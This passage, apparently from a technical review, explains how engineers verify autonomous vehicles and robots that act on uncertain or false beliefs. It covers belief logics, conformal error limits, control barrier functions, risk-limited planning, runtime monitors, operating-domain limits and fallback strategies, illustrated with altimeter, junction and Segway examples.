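The belief state is a set of possible worlds, each with its own value of altₐ. The belief operator B means that a statement is true in all of these worlds, and the possibility operator P means that it is true in at least one. The real altitude may not match the value in any of them, so the pilot can be certain of something false.

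The learning operator L runs a short program in every possible world and changes only beliefs. To read the altimeter, the pilot forgets the old perceived altitude, treats every value as possible and then keeps the values within the known error ε of the real altitude:

L(altₐ := any value; keep if (altₐ − alt)² ≤ ε²)

If the program contains a choice, the pilot has to keep the results of both branches. For example, a pilot who learns that the autopilot has switched either on or off, but not which, must allow for both. With beliefs included, the safety claim becomes:

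above ground → [(observe; control on belief; physics)*] above ground

### How the proof works, and when it stops applying

Suppose the altimeter is wrong by at most 200 feet. The pilot may now descend only from a perceived altitude above 1,200 feet, and climbs if the perceived altitude might be 1,200 feet or less. The proof has four steps:

1. In every possible world, the real altitude is at least the perceived altitude minus 200 feet.
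2. The pilot descends only if the perceived altitude is above 1,200 feet in every possible world.
3. The real altitude is therefore above 1,000 feet. This conclusion no longer contains the perceived altitude, so it is a fact about the real aircraft.
4. Losing at most 1,000 feet leaves the aircraft above the ground, and so does climbing. The next round starts from the same condition, so the argument covers any number of rounds.

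Now suppose the altimeter can really be wrong by 400 feet, although the engineers assumed 200.

| Largest real error | Perceived altitude | Lowest possible real altitude | After descending for one second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 feet | 1,250 feet | 1,050 feet | 50 feet above the ground |
| 400 feet | 1,250 feet | 850 feet | **150 feet below ground level** |
| 400 feet | 1,450 feet | 1,050 feet | 50 feet above the ground |

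The proof's reasoning is correct, but step 1 is false for this altimeter, so the proof no longer applies. The pilot may follow the rule correctly and still hit the ground. Raising the threshold to 1,400 feet would restore the guarantee, but someone would first have to discover the larger error.

The error limit must also restrict errors in the dangerous direction. One example in the paper uses the limit alt − altₐ < ε, which restricts only how far the perceived altitude can fall below the real one. An altimeter that showed 5,000 feet at a real altitude of 500 would satisfy this limit, and the pilot would descend into the ground. The paper's proof uses the opposite limit, altₐ − alt < ε, which restricts overestimates.

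However, the limit in the proof doesn't restrict underestimates. Under the paper's definitions, the pilot must then always consider very low perceived altitudes possible, so the test for descending never succeeds, and the valid proof covers an aircraft that only climbs. The paper also gives the two-sided limit in the learning program above, which includes the limit that the proof needs and allows the aircraft to descend.

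Even with the two-sided limit, the formal rule is more cautious than the one in the table. The pilot in the model considers every value within 200 feet of the real altitude, rather than a single reading. All of these values must exceed 1,200 feet, so the pilot descends only when the real altitude is above 1,400 feet. A rule based on a single reading is also safe, and engineers get this rule if they translate the example back into dL by treating the perceived altitude as an ordinary variable.

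Martins and colleagues concede that this translation is possible for such a simple example, but they argue that a new logic is needed partly because translation invites mistakes. The engineer must subtract the error from the reading if the pilot has to *believe* the aircraft is high enough, but add it if the pilot only has to consider this *possible*. A wrong sign would change the controller, and a proof checker might not detect the mistake.

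The translation also fails for claims that a system can reach a goal, such as landing. To prove such a claim in dL, an engineer needs only one successful run, which could depend on a lucky altimeter reading, whereas in d4L the pilot must still consider every possible reading. This difference is a good reason to keep beliefs explicit, but the published proof covers only safety, for one small example.

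### Whether acting on beliefs can succeed

Engineers can use d4L only after they have written a control rule. The game-based check in *A Doxastic Characterisation of Autonomous Decisive Systems*, by Astrid Rakow, comes before that step and shows whether a system could meet its goals at all by acting on its beliefs.

Rakow defines a belief as a set of *alternative realities*. Each one is a small model of the world, with a past, a present and possible futures, in which the system can simulate its options. The set may not include the real world. The belief-formation function maps the system's observations and its "hard beliefs" to such a set. Hard beliefs are statements the system never doubts because they come from its designers or a trusted source, but they can also be false.

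In her example, two cars approach each other in separate lanes on a grid. The autonomous car must avoid a collision and, if possible, turn left across the other car's lane. The autonomous car reaches the place to turn after one step. If the other car is fast, it leaves the square where their paths cross just as the autonomous car enters, so turning is safe. If the other car is slow, both cars enter that square at the same time.

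The autonomous car's distance sensor is broken, so it judges speed by colour. Its designers gave it the hard belief that red cars are fast and blue cars are slow, which is true in this example. But its colour sensor swaps red and blue when the cars are two or more squares apart.

| Other car | Colour seen at the start | First belief | Colour seen after one step | New belief | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
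| Blue and slow | Red | Fast | Blue | Slow | Drive straight on |
| Red and fast | Blue | Slow | Red | Fast | Turn left |

The first belief is false in both rows, but it does no harm because the car has to drive one step forward either way. By the time it reaches the decision point, it has the colour right. The car also believes that a car's type can't change, so it corrects its belief about the past as well, rather than concluding that a fast car has become slow.

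Rakow calls a system *autonomous-decisive* if it meets two conditions. It must always take an action that is best according to its current belief, and it must do at least as well as any strategy based directly on the same observations. The second condition excludes systems that lose useful evidence when they form their beliefs. Which action is best depends on a ranked list of goals, in which avoiding a collision comes before making the turn.

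The check first identifies which actions each possible belief would justify. It then removes from the model every move that no permitted belief justifies, and searches the remaining moves for a strategy that achieves the goals whatever the other car does. If it finds one, the same calculation produces a suitable belief-formation function. Otherwise, the designers have to change the sensors, the possible beliefs, the actions or the goals.

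Two changes to the example make the check fail. In one, the autonomous car doesn't know whether it is one step before the turning or already there. It should drive on in the first case and turn in the second, so no single action is best in both.

In the other case, the sensor swaps the colours permanently. The car then mistakes a slow car for a fast one and turns into its path. An engineer could prevent this with a fixed rule that the car turns when it believes the other car is slow. Rakow does not count this as an autonomous decision, because the car would be acting against its own belief. The rule would also cause the collision it was meant to prevent if a mechanic repaired the sensor.

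The check always produces an answer because the model has a finite number of states and possible beliefs. Richer models don't always guarantee an answer. *On the Verification of Belief Programs* (Liu and Lakemeyer, 2022) studies robot programs in which every test refers to the robot's own beliefs and both sensing and acting are noisy. It shows that some versions of the verification problem are undecidable, meaning no algorithm can answer every case.

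### How much a system needs to observe

Rakow's later report, *Framing Relevance for Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, uses the framework to find out what information a system needs. A combination of knowledge, observations and possible beliefs is sufficient if it lets the system perform as well as it would knowing the real state. The combination is relevant, in a weak sense, if the designers can't reduce any part of it without losing that performance. For example, a car approaching a pedestrian crossing doesn't need to know the colour of anyone's shirt, but it may need to know how many people are crossing if it has to decide whether a detour would be quicker.

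Knowledge about the environment can replace a sensor. Suppose a system has to calculate its average acceleration and can measure speed, position and time, but its position readings are wrong in rain. Speed and time are enough in any weather, but position and time are enough only if the system knows that it will not rain. A designer who chooses position and time therefore makes safety depend on the weather forecast being correct.

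A sufficient belief can even be false. In another version of the two-car example, the sensor always swaps the colours, so the car always believes the wrong one. But the car also wrongly associates red with slow cars, so the two errors cancel out and the car always makes the right decision. Rakow presents this as a useful freedom for designers, who can use simple beliefs that capture only what the goals require. The design is also fragile, because repairing the sensor alone would again cause a collision.

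The smallest sufficient set of observations is probably a poor choice for a real vehicle, because it includes no extra observations that could reveal an error in the others. Engineers can use it as a minimum and add independent sensors.

### Checking choices separately from beliefs

In *Verifying autonomous systems*, Fisher, Dennis and Webster (2013) propose checking the choices a system makes given its beliefs, and treating the environment separately, because nobody can model the real world exactly. They recommend putting the important decisions in a separate program, a *rational agent*, with explicit beliefs, goals and intentions. Ordinary control software steers the vehicle and notifies the agent when something important changes.

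Their main requirement is that the agent never intends anything that it believes will lead to a bad outcome:

B(φ leads to something bad) → not I(φ)

Here φ is a possible goal and I means "intends". A model checker runs the agent with every combination of incoming information. This does not require knowing which combinations could occur in reality.

In one example, a rescue robot searches a building after an earthquake. The checker can confirm that if the robot believes it can leave, it believes either that it has found a person or that the area is empty. But that belief may be wrong, so the robot may still leave somebody under the rubble. To prove that the area really is empty, engineers have to add the assumption that the sensors always detect people, and justify that assumption by other means.

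For example, engineers can prove that a satellite's agent will try to return the satellite to its path once it believes the satellite has left it. They can't prove that the satellite will always stay on its path, because a leaking fuel line may push it off. While attempting the first proof, the researchers found a bug that could make the agent try to send the satellite to two places at once if a request to move elsewhere arrived during the recovery.

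The researchers also checked a decision program for an unmanned aircraft against three British aviation rules. One requires aircraft approaching head-on to turn right, and another normally requires aircraft near an aerodrome to turn left. The researchers note that formal checking can expose inconsistencies in the rules, and these two appear to conflict if aircraft meet head-on near an aerodrome. For head-on encounters, they verified that the agent *believes* it is turning right, which could be false if the rudder has jammed.

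Fisher and colleagues compare their approach to the way people judge one another. In their view, people behave safely if they consider all the information they have and competently choose the safest option. Aircraft certification usually assumes that a pilot will try to keep the aircraft safe, but engineers can prove the equivalent for a software agent.

One objection is that the cyclist at the roundabout needs protection from the car, whatever the car believed. Another is that an agent could pass the test because its program never classifies any outcome as bad, so it can never intend something that it believes is bad. The researchers answer the first objection by dividing the safety argument in two. One part shows that the agent chooses correctly given its beliefs, and the other shows that the beliefs are accurate and reliable. Their article covers only the first part.

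This reply is sound as long as somebody does the second part. But they also claim that the most crucial aspect of verification is to show that the agent never deliberately makes an unsafe choice, and the accidents described earlier are evidence against this. The software that locked the Warsaw airliner's reversers and the software that shut down Mars Polar Lander's engines both acted correctly on what they believed, so both would probably have passed that test.

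The Tempe accident shows another limitation of the simple requirement. Just before the impact, Uber's software had determined that it could not avoid a collision, so braking and not braking both led to something bad, and the requirement gave no reason to choose one over the other. Comparing the severity of the outcomes would have made braking the better choice. Fisher and colleagues list severity and probability as future work.

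### From a camera image to an error limit

An altimeter's manufacturer may be able to supply an error limit. A neural network that estimates distance from camera images has no such specification, and its errors can depend on the light, the background or a sticker on a sign. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* describes one form a limit could take, called a *perception contract*. For each real state, the contract gives a set of estimates large enough to contain the network's actual outputs but small enough that the controller stays safe with any of them.

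The proof also has to cover the *closed loop*, in which the network's estimate affects the steering, which moves the vehicle and so changes the next image. A small error in one estimate may be harmless in itself but lead the vehicle to a place where the network performs worse.

One way to avoid modelling images is to replace the network with its error rates. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) does this for TaxiNet, a Boeing network that helps an aircraft follow a runway's centreline. The method tests the network on a representative set of images and takes the rates from a *confusion matrix*, a table of how often the network gives each answer for each real state. A program can then calculate the probability that the aircraft strays too far from the line.

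The result depends on how well the table represents the network's behaviour during a real run. If the probabilities depend only on the aircraft's current position, the model treats errors in successive images as independent. It would then greatly underestimate the chance that a patch of glare causes errors for five seconds in a row, as happened with the missed recumbent bicycles in the earlier example.

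*Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (2025) points out that a calculated probability is a safety guarantee only if the model includes everything the real system can do. The paper says some earlier methods assumed this, and it proposes models that come with their own guarantee. It tests them on automatic emergency braking, partly with a current object detector in the CARLA driving simulator. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) similarly criticizes an older approach that replaced the camera and network with a simpler approximation. The developers of that approach measured how often the approximation was right but had no formal limit on how often it could be wrong.

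### Error limits from recorded runs

Engineers can calculate an error limit from data using *conformal prediction*. They record the network's error in N comparable cases, sort the errors from smallest to largest, and take the one at position (N + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up. With 99 recorded errors and α = 0.05, this is the 95th smallest. A new error has at least a 95 percent chance of being no larger than this if the new case comes from the same source as the recorded ones.

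A vehicle makes many estimates in one run, and the limit on estimation error has to hold for all of them. The simplest solution is to divide the permitted 5 percent among the steps, which gives each step 0.1 percent in a run of 50 steps. The engineers then need at least 999 recorded runs, and with exactly that many, the limit for each step is the largest error recorded at that step. Limits this wide can make a safe controller appear unsafe.

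*Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025) obtains tighter limits by accounting for how errors depend on the real state. For example, a camera image may blur at high speed, and lidar may reflect badly at certain angles. The method divides the possible states into regions and calculates a separate limit for each.

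In the aircraft example, suppose the altimeter is wrong by at most 50 feet below 2,000 feet and by at most 200 feet at higher altitudes. With a single error limit of 200 feet, the pilot can descend only from a reading above 1,200 feet. With separate limits, a reading above 1,050 feet is enough. If the aircraft were above 2,000 feet, the altimeter would read at least 1,800 feet, so a reading of 1,100 feet can only come from the region with the smaller error.

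The method then uses *reachability analysis*, which calculates all the states the vehicle could reach at each step given its physics, its controller and the error limits. If none of them is unsafe, the vehicle is safe at the chosen level of confidence. When the set of reachable states crosses into another region, the calculation splits into branches. The researchers merge similar branches, which makes the calculation faster but less precise. On a simple simulated car with a camera and a one-tenth-scale racing car with lidar, their reachable sets were significantly smaller than those from a method whose error limits varied with time.

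A confidence level of 95 percent is much weaker than the worst-case guarantee in the aircraft proof. It applies to a new run under the same conditions as the recorded ones, not to every run. If the engineers recorded only clear days, it does not cover fog. Higher confidence requires more data. An error limit that fails in at most one run in 10 million would need about 10 million recorded runs, although not every failure would cause a collision.

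### Replacing the camera with generated images

A more ambitious approach keeps the network in the proof and replaces the camera with a learned model that generates an image for each state. It is hard to make this model realistic enough to be useful but simple enough to analyse. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) uses a model that always generates the same image for the same state, and reports tests on a braking system in CARLA and three standard control tasks.

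Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, object that a single image per state leaves out changes in the surroundings, such as the lighting. Older image generators varied their images with random numbers that had no physical meaning, so a proof over a range of those numbers did not show which lighting conditions it covered. The new model instead uses a few physical quantities, each with a stated range. Engineers can compare these ranges with the operational domain model (ODM) to see which conditions the proof leaves out.

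The verification procedure divides the possible starting states into small cells. It simulates many runs from each cell and marks the whole cell as unsafe if any run ends in a confirmed violation. For the remaining cells, it calculates limits at each step on the images the car could receive, the commands the network could give in response and the states that could follow. If the limits are too loose to show whether a cell is safe, the procedure divides the problem into smaller parts, analyses several steps together or works backwards from the unsafe states.

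On an emergency braking test with an older image generator, the previous best method left 38 percent of the starting states undecided, while the new procedure decided all of them. On a version with colour images, which nobody had verified before, the new procedure decided more than 80 percent using the new image model. These figures count cells that the procedure marked as unsafe as well as those it marked as safe.

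This is progress, since earlier methods could not complete the calculation even for a simple braking task. But the proof is about the generated images, and Akinwande and colleagues state that it carries over to the real system only as far as the image model is faithful. They trained that model on images from a simulated camera, so the generated images could differ from the simulator's, which could in turn differ from images of a real road.

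The evidence of faithfulness is that the model reproduced images it had not seen in training better than the older generators did. This is encouraging, but a neural network can respond very differently to two images that look almost the same, so a low average difference between images doesn't limit the difference between the resulting braking commands. Geng and colleagues also question whether generated images are a valid substitute for the real environment, which is one reason they measure the network's errors instead.

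Akinwande and colleagues cite research in which failures found in learned world models also occurred in real systems. This supports using generated images to search for dangerous cases, because engineers can check each one with a real camera. The research is weaker support for a claim of safety, because a safety proof based on the model doesn't cover conditions the model never generates, such as low sun through a dirty windscreen.

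## Acting safely and detecting error while the system runs

Engineers finish their hazard tables and proofs before a car goes into service, but on the road it may meet conditions that the tables and proofs didn't cover. Designers can still make the controller allow for errors in its belief and add checks for signs of error.

### How sure the car must be before it enters

At the junction in the earlier example, a needless stop does an average harm of 0.1, and entering when a cyclist is there does an average harm of 50. If the car puts the probability of a cyclist at p, the expected harm of entering is 50p. The expected harm of stopping is 0.1 × (1 − p), because the stop is needless only if nobody is there. Stopping is therefore the better choice when

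50p > 0.1 × (1 − p), or p > 0.1 / 50.1, about 0.2 percent

By these figures, the 2 percent threshold in the first junction example was ten times too high.

Under this rule, the car should stop even when the original detector reports nothing, because the chance of a cyclist is still 0.002 / 0.857, or about 0.23 percent. Stopping at every junction would do an average harm of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 per approach, less than the 0.1045 from following the detector, but the car would never get anywhere. With the more sensitive detector, the chance of a cyclist when nothing is reported falls to 0.12 percent, which is low enough for the car to enter.

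The threshold also depends on the road. Where traffic follows closely and a needless stop does an average harm of 10, the threshold for stopping should be 10 / 60, or about 17 percent.

The rule minimises harm only if the probability is *calibrated*, meaning that cyclists are present on 0.1 percent of the approaches where the car estimates a 0.1 percent chance of one. Suppose the car estimates 0.1 percent in fog when the true frequency is 2 percent. It drives on, and the expected harm is 0.02 × 50 = 1, about ten times the harm of stopping.

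Testers can easily overlook this error. Suppose fog covers 5 percent of approaches and cyclists are present only on those. A car that always reports a 0.1 percent chance of a cyclist is then perfectly calibrated on average. In 10,000 approaches, it would predict ten cyclists and meet ten, all in fog.

Other methods use an error limit, a whole plan or a record of past errors, but each relies on its own assumption:

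| Method | Input | Computation | Guarantee | What breaks it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost threshold | A probability and the cost of each mistake | Compares the expected harm of each action | Lowest expected harm | The probability or the costs are wrong |
| Worst-case margin | An estimate and a limit on its error | Allows only commands that are safe for every state within the limit | The real state stays safe | The real error exceeds the limit |
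| Limit on the chance of harm | A belief, with models of actions and sensors | Combines the risks of all steps in a plan | The risk stays below the limit | The belief or a model is wrong, or the search misses a risk |
| Conformal prediction | Errors from past cases | Finds a margin that covered enough of them | The margin covers new cases as often, on average | New cases differ from the past ones |

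### A margin for the largest possible error

A *control barrier function* h gives each state a number that is positive inside the safe region and zero at its edge. The controller may let h fall, but only slowly when h is close to zero. Suppose a robot must not pass a line 2 metres ahead of its starting point. After the robot has moved x metres towards the line, h is 2 − x. If the robot can set its speed v (in metres per second) directly, a suitable rule is v ≤ 2 − x, which lowers the speed limit as the robot approaches the line.

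The robot has only an estimate x̂ of its position. Cosner, Singletary and colleagues (2021), in *Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, tighten the rule to allow for an error of up to ε. For a command u, it becomes

(rate of change of h at x̂ under u) − (a + b × ‖u‖) ≥ −α(h(x̂))

The function α is zero when h is zero and rises with h. The terms a and b are proportional to ε and to how quickly the other parts of the formula can change between x̂ and the real position. For the simple robot, the rule becomes v ≤ 2 − x̂ − ε. With ε = 0.4 metres, the robot may drive at up to 0.6 metres per second at a believed position of 1 metre. It stops at a believed position of 1.6 metres, so its real position is at most 2 metres.

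Cosner's team tested the method on a Segway that drove towards such a line at 1 metre per second and estimated its position with a camera. With an ordinary barrier function, the estimated position stayed short of the line, but the real Segway crossed it after 6.7 seconds. With a 0.4-metre margin, both the estimated position and the real Segway stayed short of the line. The team had set this margin by comparing the camera's estimates with more accurate measurements, so it applies only to conditions like those of their trials.

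The guarantee also requires a safe command to exist at every moment. A Segway has to roll forward a little to lean back before it can brake. The controller therefore allows a command only if a backup controller could still bring the machine to a stable upright position without crossing the line.

A fixed margin can fail when the sensor data look unlike anything in a neural network's training. *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2020), which introduced the tightened rule, examines how the largest error depends on how densely the training data cover the possible states. Yun and Azizan (2025), in *ATOM-CBF*, instead make the margin grow with the network's uncertainty about each new sensor reading y:

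ε(y) = φ × Unc(y)

Unc(y) is an uncertainty score, and φ is the largest ratio of real error to that score in a set of ordinary readings, after outliers are removed. Two scores were compared. A *deep ensemble* trains several networks from different starting points and measures how much their answers differ. SCOD uses a single network and estimates how much a reading differs from the network's training data.

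In their simulation, a small racing car's network had learned to locate small round obstacles from lidar data. The car then met large squares, triangles and stars, in 1,000 runs for each method:

| Margin | Reached the goal | Got stuck | Collided |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.6% | 18.4% | 18.0% |
| Based on SCOD | 96.1% | 3.9% | 0% |
| Based on the ensemble | 33.7% | 66.3% | 0% |

A simulated four-legged robot in dense fog collided in 97 of 100 runs without a margin, and in none with either score.

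With SCOD, the calculated range for the distance to the obstacle contained the real distance only about 21 percent of the time, so the impressive collision figures don't come from a valid error limit. The car probably avoided the obstacles because steering a little wider was enough to clear a single stationary object whose size the controller already knew. The same margin might be too small in a crowded street.

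### Limiting the chance of harm over a whole plan

A safety margin sized for the worst case can be so large that a robot never moves. Planners can instead allow a small, limited risk. They commonly model the task as a *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP), in which actions have uncertain effects and the system receives only imperfect observations. According to *Risk-Aware Reasoning for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), a chance-constrained POMDP adds a limit on the probability of breaking a safety rule.

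The limit has to cover a whole plan, because small risks add up. *Bi-directional Value Learning for Risk-aware Planning Under Uncertainty* (2019) gives the risk of a policy π, starting from belief b₀, as

risk = 1 − E[ Πₖ (1 − p(failure | bₖ, π(bₖ))) ]

The product is the chance of completing every step without a failure, and E averages over the beliefs the system may come to hold. A car that accepts a 0.1 percent chance of pulling out in front of a cyclist at each of 100 junctions has a total risk of 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5 percent. To keep the total below 1 percent, it may accept only about 0.01 percent at each junction.

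The planner RAO\* searches through possible sequences of actions and observations, and discards branches that break the risk limit. It can't always search every branch in time. *Expectation Optimization with Probabilistic Guarantees in POMDPs with Discounted-sum Objectives* (2018) gives an example in which the search stops early and counts an unexplored branch as having no risk. RAO\* then accepts a plan with an estimated risk of 1/4, under a limit of 2/3, when the real risk is 3/4. The planner has perfect information about the real state in this example, so its only false belief is about the plan. *Risk Aware Adaptive Belief-dependent Probabilistically Constrained Continuous POMDP Planning* (2022) adds that RAO\*'s test for discarding actions can miss one that breaks the limit.

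An action's average harm can also look acceptable even when the belief gives dangerous states a substantial probability. *Risk-Averse Online POMDP Planning via CVaR of the Immediate Cost* (2026) therefore proposes using the *conditional value at risk*, the average harm over the worst part of the belief. If the chance of a cyclist is 1.2 percent, entering has an average harm of 0.6. Over the worst 5 percent of the belief, the average is 0.6 / 0.05, or 12, so a planner using this measure is much more cautious.

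Calculating the risk is harder when the system is unsure what the objects around it are. A robot may have to keep farther away from a person than from a bin. If ten objects are nearby and each could belong to any of five classes, there are 5¹⁰, or nearly 10 million, combinations to check. *Online Hybrid-Belief POMDP with Coupled Semantic-Geometric Models* (2025) presents a way to calculate the probability of safety in real time without checking every combination. It also notes that a system with uncertain beliefs can't always guarantee that it will meet its safety conditions, so a planner needs a fallback for when no plan is safe enough.

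All these calculations start from the system's own belief. If the planner assumes a 0.1 percent chance of a cyclist at each junction but the real chance is 2 percent, it calculates a risk of 9.5 percent over 100 junctions when the real risk is about 87 percent.

### Margins based on past errors

Conformal prediction can set margins for a running robot as well as error limits for proofs. In *Perceive With Confidence*, Dixit, Mei and colleagues (2024) used it to enlarge the boxes that a detector draws around furniture. For each example room, they found the smallest enlargement that covered all the furniture from every viewpoint they sampled. They then chose an enlargement of 0.73 metres, which was large enough to cover the furniture in a new room with 85 percent probability.

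Averaging over viewpoints would have given a margin of only 0.02 metres. But a robot that steers around enlarged boxes takes different paths and so sees the furniture from new angles, where the detector may do worse. Dixit's team used the worst viewpoint in each room so that the margin wouldn't depend on the robot's path.

A four-legged robot ran with both margins in 30 arrangements of chairs. It completed 90 percent of the trials safely with the larger margin, but hit a chair in half the trials with the smaller one. Thirty trials are too few to confirm the 85 percent target precisely, but the difference between the two margins is convincing.

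To stop the large boxes from blocking its way, the robot treats a place as occupied only if every view so far has marked it occupied. One wrong view can therefore permanently erase a real chair from the robot's map. The guarantee covers all views of a room together, so this should happen in no more than 15 percent of rooms, provided the new rooms resemble the example rooms and nothing in them moves.

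Pedestrians do move, and their behaviour changes with the crowd. Guo, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *CoCoNav*, adjust the margin around each forecast while the robot is walking. In simplified form, the rule is

new margin = old margin + η × (miss − δ)

Here "miss" is 1 if the last forecast was wrong by more than the margin and 0 otherwise, δ is the tolerated share of misses, and η sets the size of the adjustment. If δ is 10 percent and η is 0.5 metres, each miss widens the margin by 45 centimetres and each good forecast narrows it by 5, so the changes cancel out when one forecast in ten misses.

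The robot plans a path and then checks it against these margins. If the path fails, the robot tries alternatives such as slowing down or braking while turning. The resulting guarantee has the form

share of moments too close to a pedestrian ≤ δ + r + B + N

The term r shrinks towards zero over time. B is the share of moments when the software has lost track of a relevant pedestrian, and N is the share when no available action passes the check. If B is 3 percent and N is 4 percent, a 10 percent target guarantees only that the long-run average failure rate will be at most 17 percent. Because this is an average, all the failures could occur in one crowded minute.

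Guo and colleagues ran only ten simulated trials of each setting. With 12 pedestrians in a 10-metre square, the robot reached its goal in at least eight of the ten trials and collided in at most one. In a separate comparison with a similar crowd, their method had two collisions. A rival method that treated its margins as strict limits rarely collided, but with eight pedestrians coming towards the robot, it took about 102 seconds, compared with 39 for Guo and colleagues' method.

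An average can hide differences between places as well as between moments. *Conformal Constraint Tightening for Chance-Constrained Motion Planning with Unknown Dynamics* (2026) stresses that its guarantee does not apply to each task separately. A robot with a 95 percent guarantee could be safe on every run in 19 warehouses and fail on every run in the twentieth.

Conformal prediction can also produce a set of possible answers instead of a distance. *CovNav* (2026) describes an earlier system, KnowNo, in which a language model plans a robot's actions. The robot asks a person for help if the set contains more than one option, so it doesn't ask when the set contains a single wrong option.

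### Signs that a belief is wrong

A margin helps only if it is large enough, so designers also add monitors that compare the system's beliefs with other evidence, most directly from independent sensors. Suppose the car at the junction has a separate radar that detects 90 percent of cyclists, whatever the main detector reports. If the car stops whenever the radar detects a cyclist, the harm from misses falls from 0.1 to 0.01 per approach.

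The benefit is smaller if both sensors can fail for the same reason. If a parked van hides the cyclist from both in a fifth of the misses, the radar detects the cyclist in 90 percent of the other four fifths, or 72 percent of all the misses, and the harm falls only to 0.028.

Failed predictions can reveal false beliefs about the vehicle itself. A car that expects to brake at 6 metres per second squared should lose 3 metres per second of speed in half a second. If it loses only 1, the road is probably icy. A car that tests its brakes gently before a junction can detect weak braking while it still has room to stop.

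Physically implausible beliefs, such as Schiaparelli's negative altitude, are easy to check for. This check usually won't catch a missed cyclist, because an empty road is plausible. Changes in a system's beliefs over time can reveal more. In Tempe, a vehicle seemed to turn into a cyclist, and in San Francisco, a person seemed to vanish. Neither happens in the real world, so a monitor could have treated either change as a sign of error.

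Monitors can also look for unfamiliar data. The two scores that Yun and Azizan used separated the large square, triangular and star-shaped obstacles well from the small round ones, but those differences were deliberately extreme. Another weakness of an ensemble is that its networks learn from the same data. If that data includes no recumbent bicycles, all the networks may miss one and classify the road as empty.

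A monitor that relies on the same faulty belief as the planner can't detect the error. If it checks the car's path only against the planner's list of objects, it will approve a path through a cyclist missing from the list. The check in Guo and colleagues' robot has this limitation because it covers only the pedestrians the software is tracking. Their guarantee needs an added term, B, for everyone else, and the robot can't measure B by itself. In the Segway test, a monitor that read only the estimated position would have recorded a safe run while the real machine crossed the line.

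Such a monitor is still useful against bad decisions. If a car detects a cyclist and enters anyway, the monitor could stop it because the cyclist is on the list. To catch an object that the car failed to detect, the monitor needs evidence that the planner did not use.

### Recognising the edge of the ODM

Many of these methods fail together when a system leaves its operational domain model (ODM), because their error limits and recorded data come from conditions inside it. Hawkins and colleagues devote the seventh of SACE's eight stages to this problem. Conditions can change without warning, as when a flash flood covers a road. The boundary of the ODM can also be vague. For example, an agricultural robot may be able to work in rain but not in snow, and have no clear rule for sleet.

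A system can also be wrong about whether it is inside its ODM. Often it can't measure the boundary directly and has to use a substitute. A car with a limit on rainfall might use the sensor that controls its windscreen wipers. This is acceptable if the wipers switch to their fastest setting before the rain reaches the limit, because the car then reacts early. Similarly, a drone that can fly in steady winds of up to 15 kilometres per hour might treat 12 as its limit, to allow for measurement errors and delays.

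If the wind keeps rising above and falling below 12, the drone could switch repeatedly between modes. Hawkins and colleagues suggest that a system should treat itself as outside the ODM for a minimum period after each crossing. They also ask developers to test the system as it approaches and crosses the boundary in both directions. In each case, the system could detect the boundary too early or too late, detect one that isn't there, miss a real one, or keep its conclusion for too long or not long enough.

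Limiting each condition separately may not keep a vehicle safe. One example in the guidance allows a vehicle to drive through fog in daytime if visibility is at least 10 metres and its speed is below 60 miles per hour. At just under 60 miles per hour, a car that brakes at 7 metres per second squared needs about 51 metres to stop. To stop within 10 metres, it would have to drive at no more than about 26 miles per hour, even with no reaction time. The example illustrates how conditions combine and isn't a recommended limit, but a car that followed it could believe it was inside its ODM and still be unable to stop before hitting an obstacle it had detected.

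### Looking again, slowing down, stopping or handing over

When a monitor raises a warning, the system still has to choose an action. Gathering more information is often the best choice if there is time. At the junction, after the original detector has reported nothing, the expected harm is about 0.117 if the car enters and 0.1 if it stops. If the car takes a second, independent look before deciding, the expected harm falls to about 0.007:

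0.0023 × 0.02 × 50 + 0.9977 × 0.05 × 0.1 ≈ 0.007

The first term is the harm from missing the cyclist twice, and the second is the harm from a new false alarm. But if a parked van hides the cyclist, it will also block the view in ten more images from the same spot. The car would learn more by edging forward until it can see past the van. *CovNav* mentions a related use of conformal prediction, in which a robot explores further when its set of possible answers is too large.

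Slowing down gives a system more time to look and reduces the harm if it is wrong. At half the speed, a car needs a quarter of the braking distance and records twice as many images over the same stretch of road. Slowing down also usually surprises the driver behind less than a full stop would. But it can prolong a danger, for example if the car is already on a level crossing.

Stopping is the usual fallback, but it can be unsafe. On a fast road, a car that stopped whenever the chance of a cyclist exceeded 0.2 percent would cause more harm than it prevented. A drone that a storm has blown out to sea can't safely land where it is. Guo and colleagues therefore check braking the same way as any other action. If no action passes, their robot brakes anyway and records that it had no certified choice.

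Some analyses assume that the fallback is safe. Braman and Murray, in *Safety Verification of Fault Tolerant Goal-based Control Programs with Estimation Uncertainty* (2008), calculate the chance of failure from pairs of real and estimated states. In their simplest example, a condition is either good or poor, and the software estimates which. If both the condition and the estimate are good, the task continues. If both are poor, the system enters a state called "Safing", which doesn't count as a failure. A mismatch in either direction is unsafe. If the condition stays good and the estimate has a 1 percent chance of being wrong at each step, the chance of failure within five steps is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 4.9 percent.

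The method assumes the error at each step depends only on the real state at that step, so an error that persists for many steps would make the calculation invalid. Not counting "Safing" as a failure is reasonable for a spacecraft that can wait for instructions with its solar panels facing the sun, but would be a mistake for a robotaxi, whose fallback can injure someone, as happened in San Francisco.

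Designers therefore need to choose a fallback for each situation. Hawkins and colleagues call this a *minimum risk strategy* and require evidence that the system can carry it out. The best strategy may be to return to the ODM. For example, a submersible that has sunk too deep may be able to rise again, but a car can't leave bad weather so easily. Hawkins and colleagues also point out that the engineers who decide whether a risk is acceptable are usually not the people exposed to it, so developers should document the basis for the decision.

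Handing control to a person who may have better evidence takes time. SACE cites a finding that a human driver took around 35 seconds to stabilise the steering after taking over from an autonomous car. At 30 metres per second, the car would travel more than a kilometre in that time. People are also poor at monitoring a machine that rarely requires intervention, and they lose their skills if they seldom practise. A person who misunderstands what the machine is doing may take over when its action was safe, or the person and the machine may each operate as if the other is in control.

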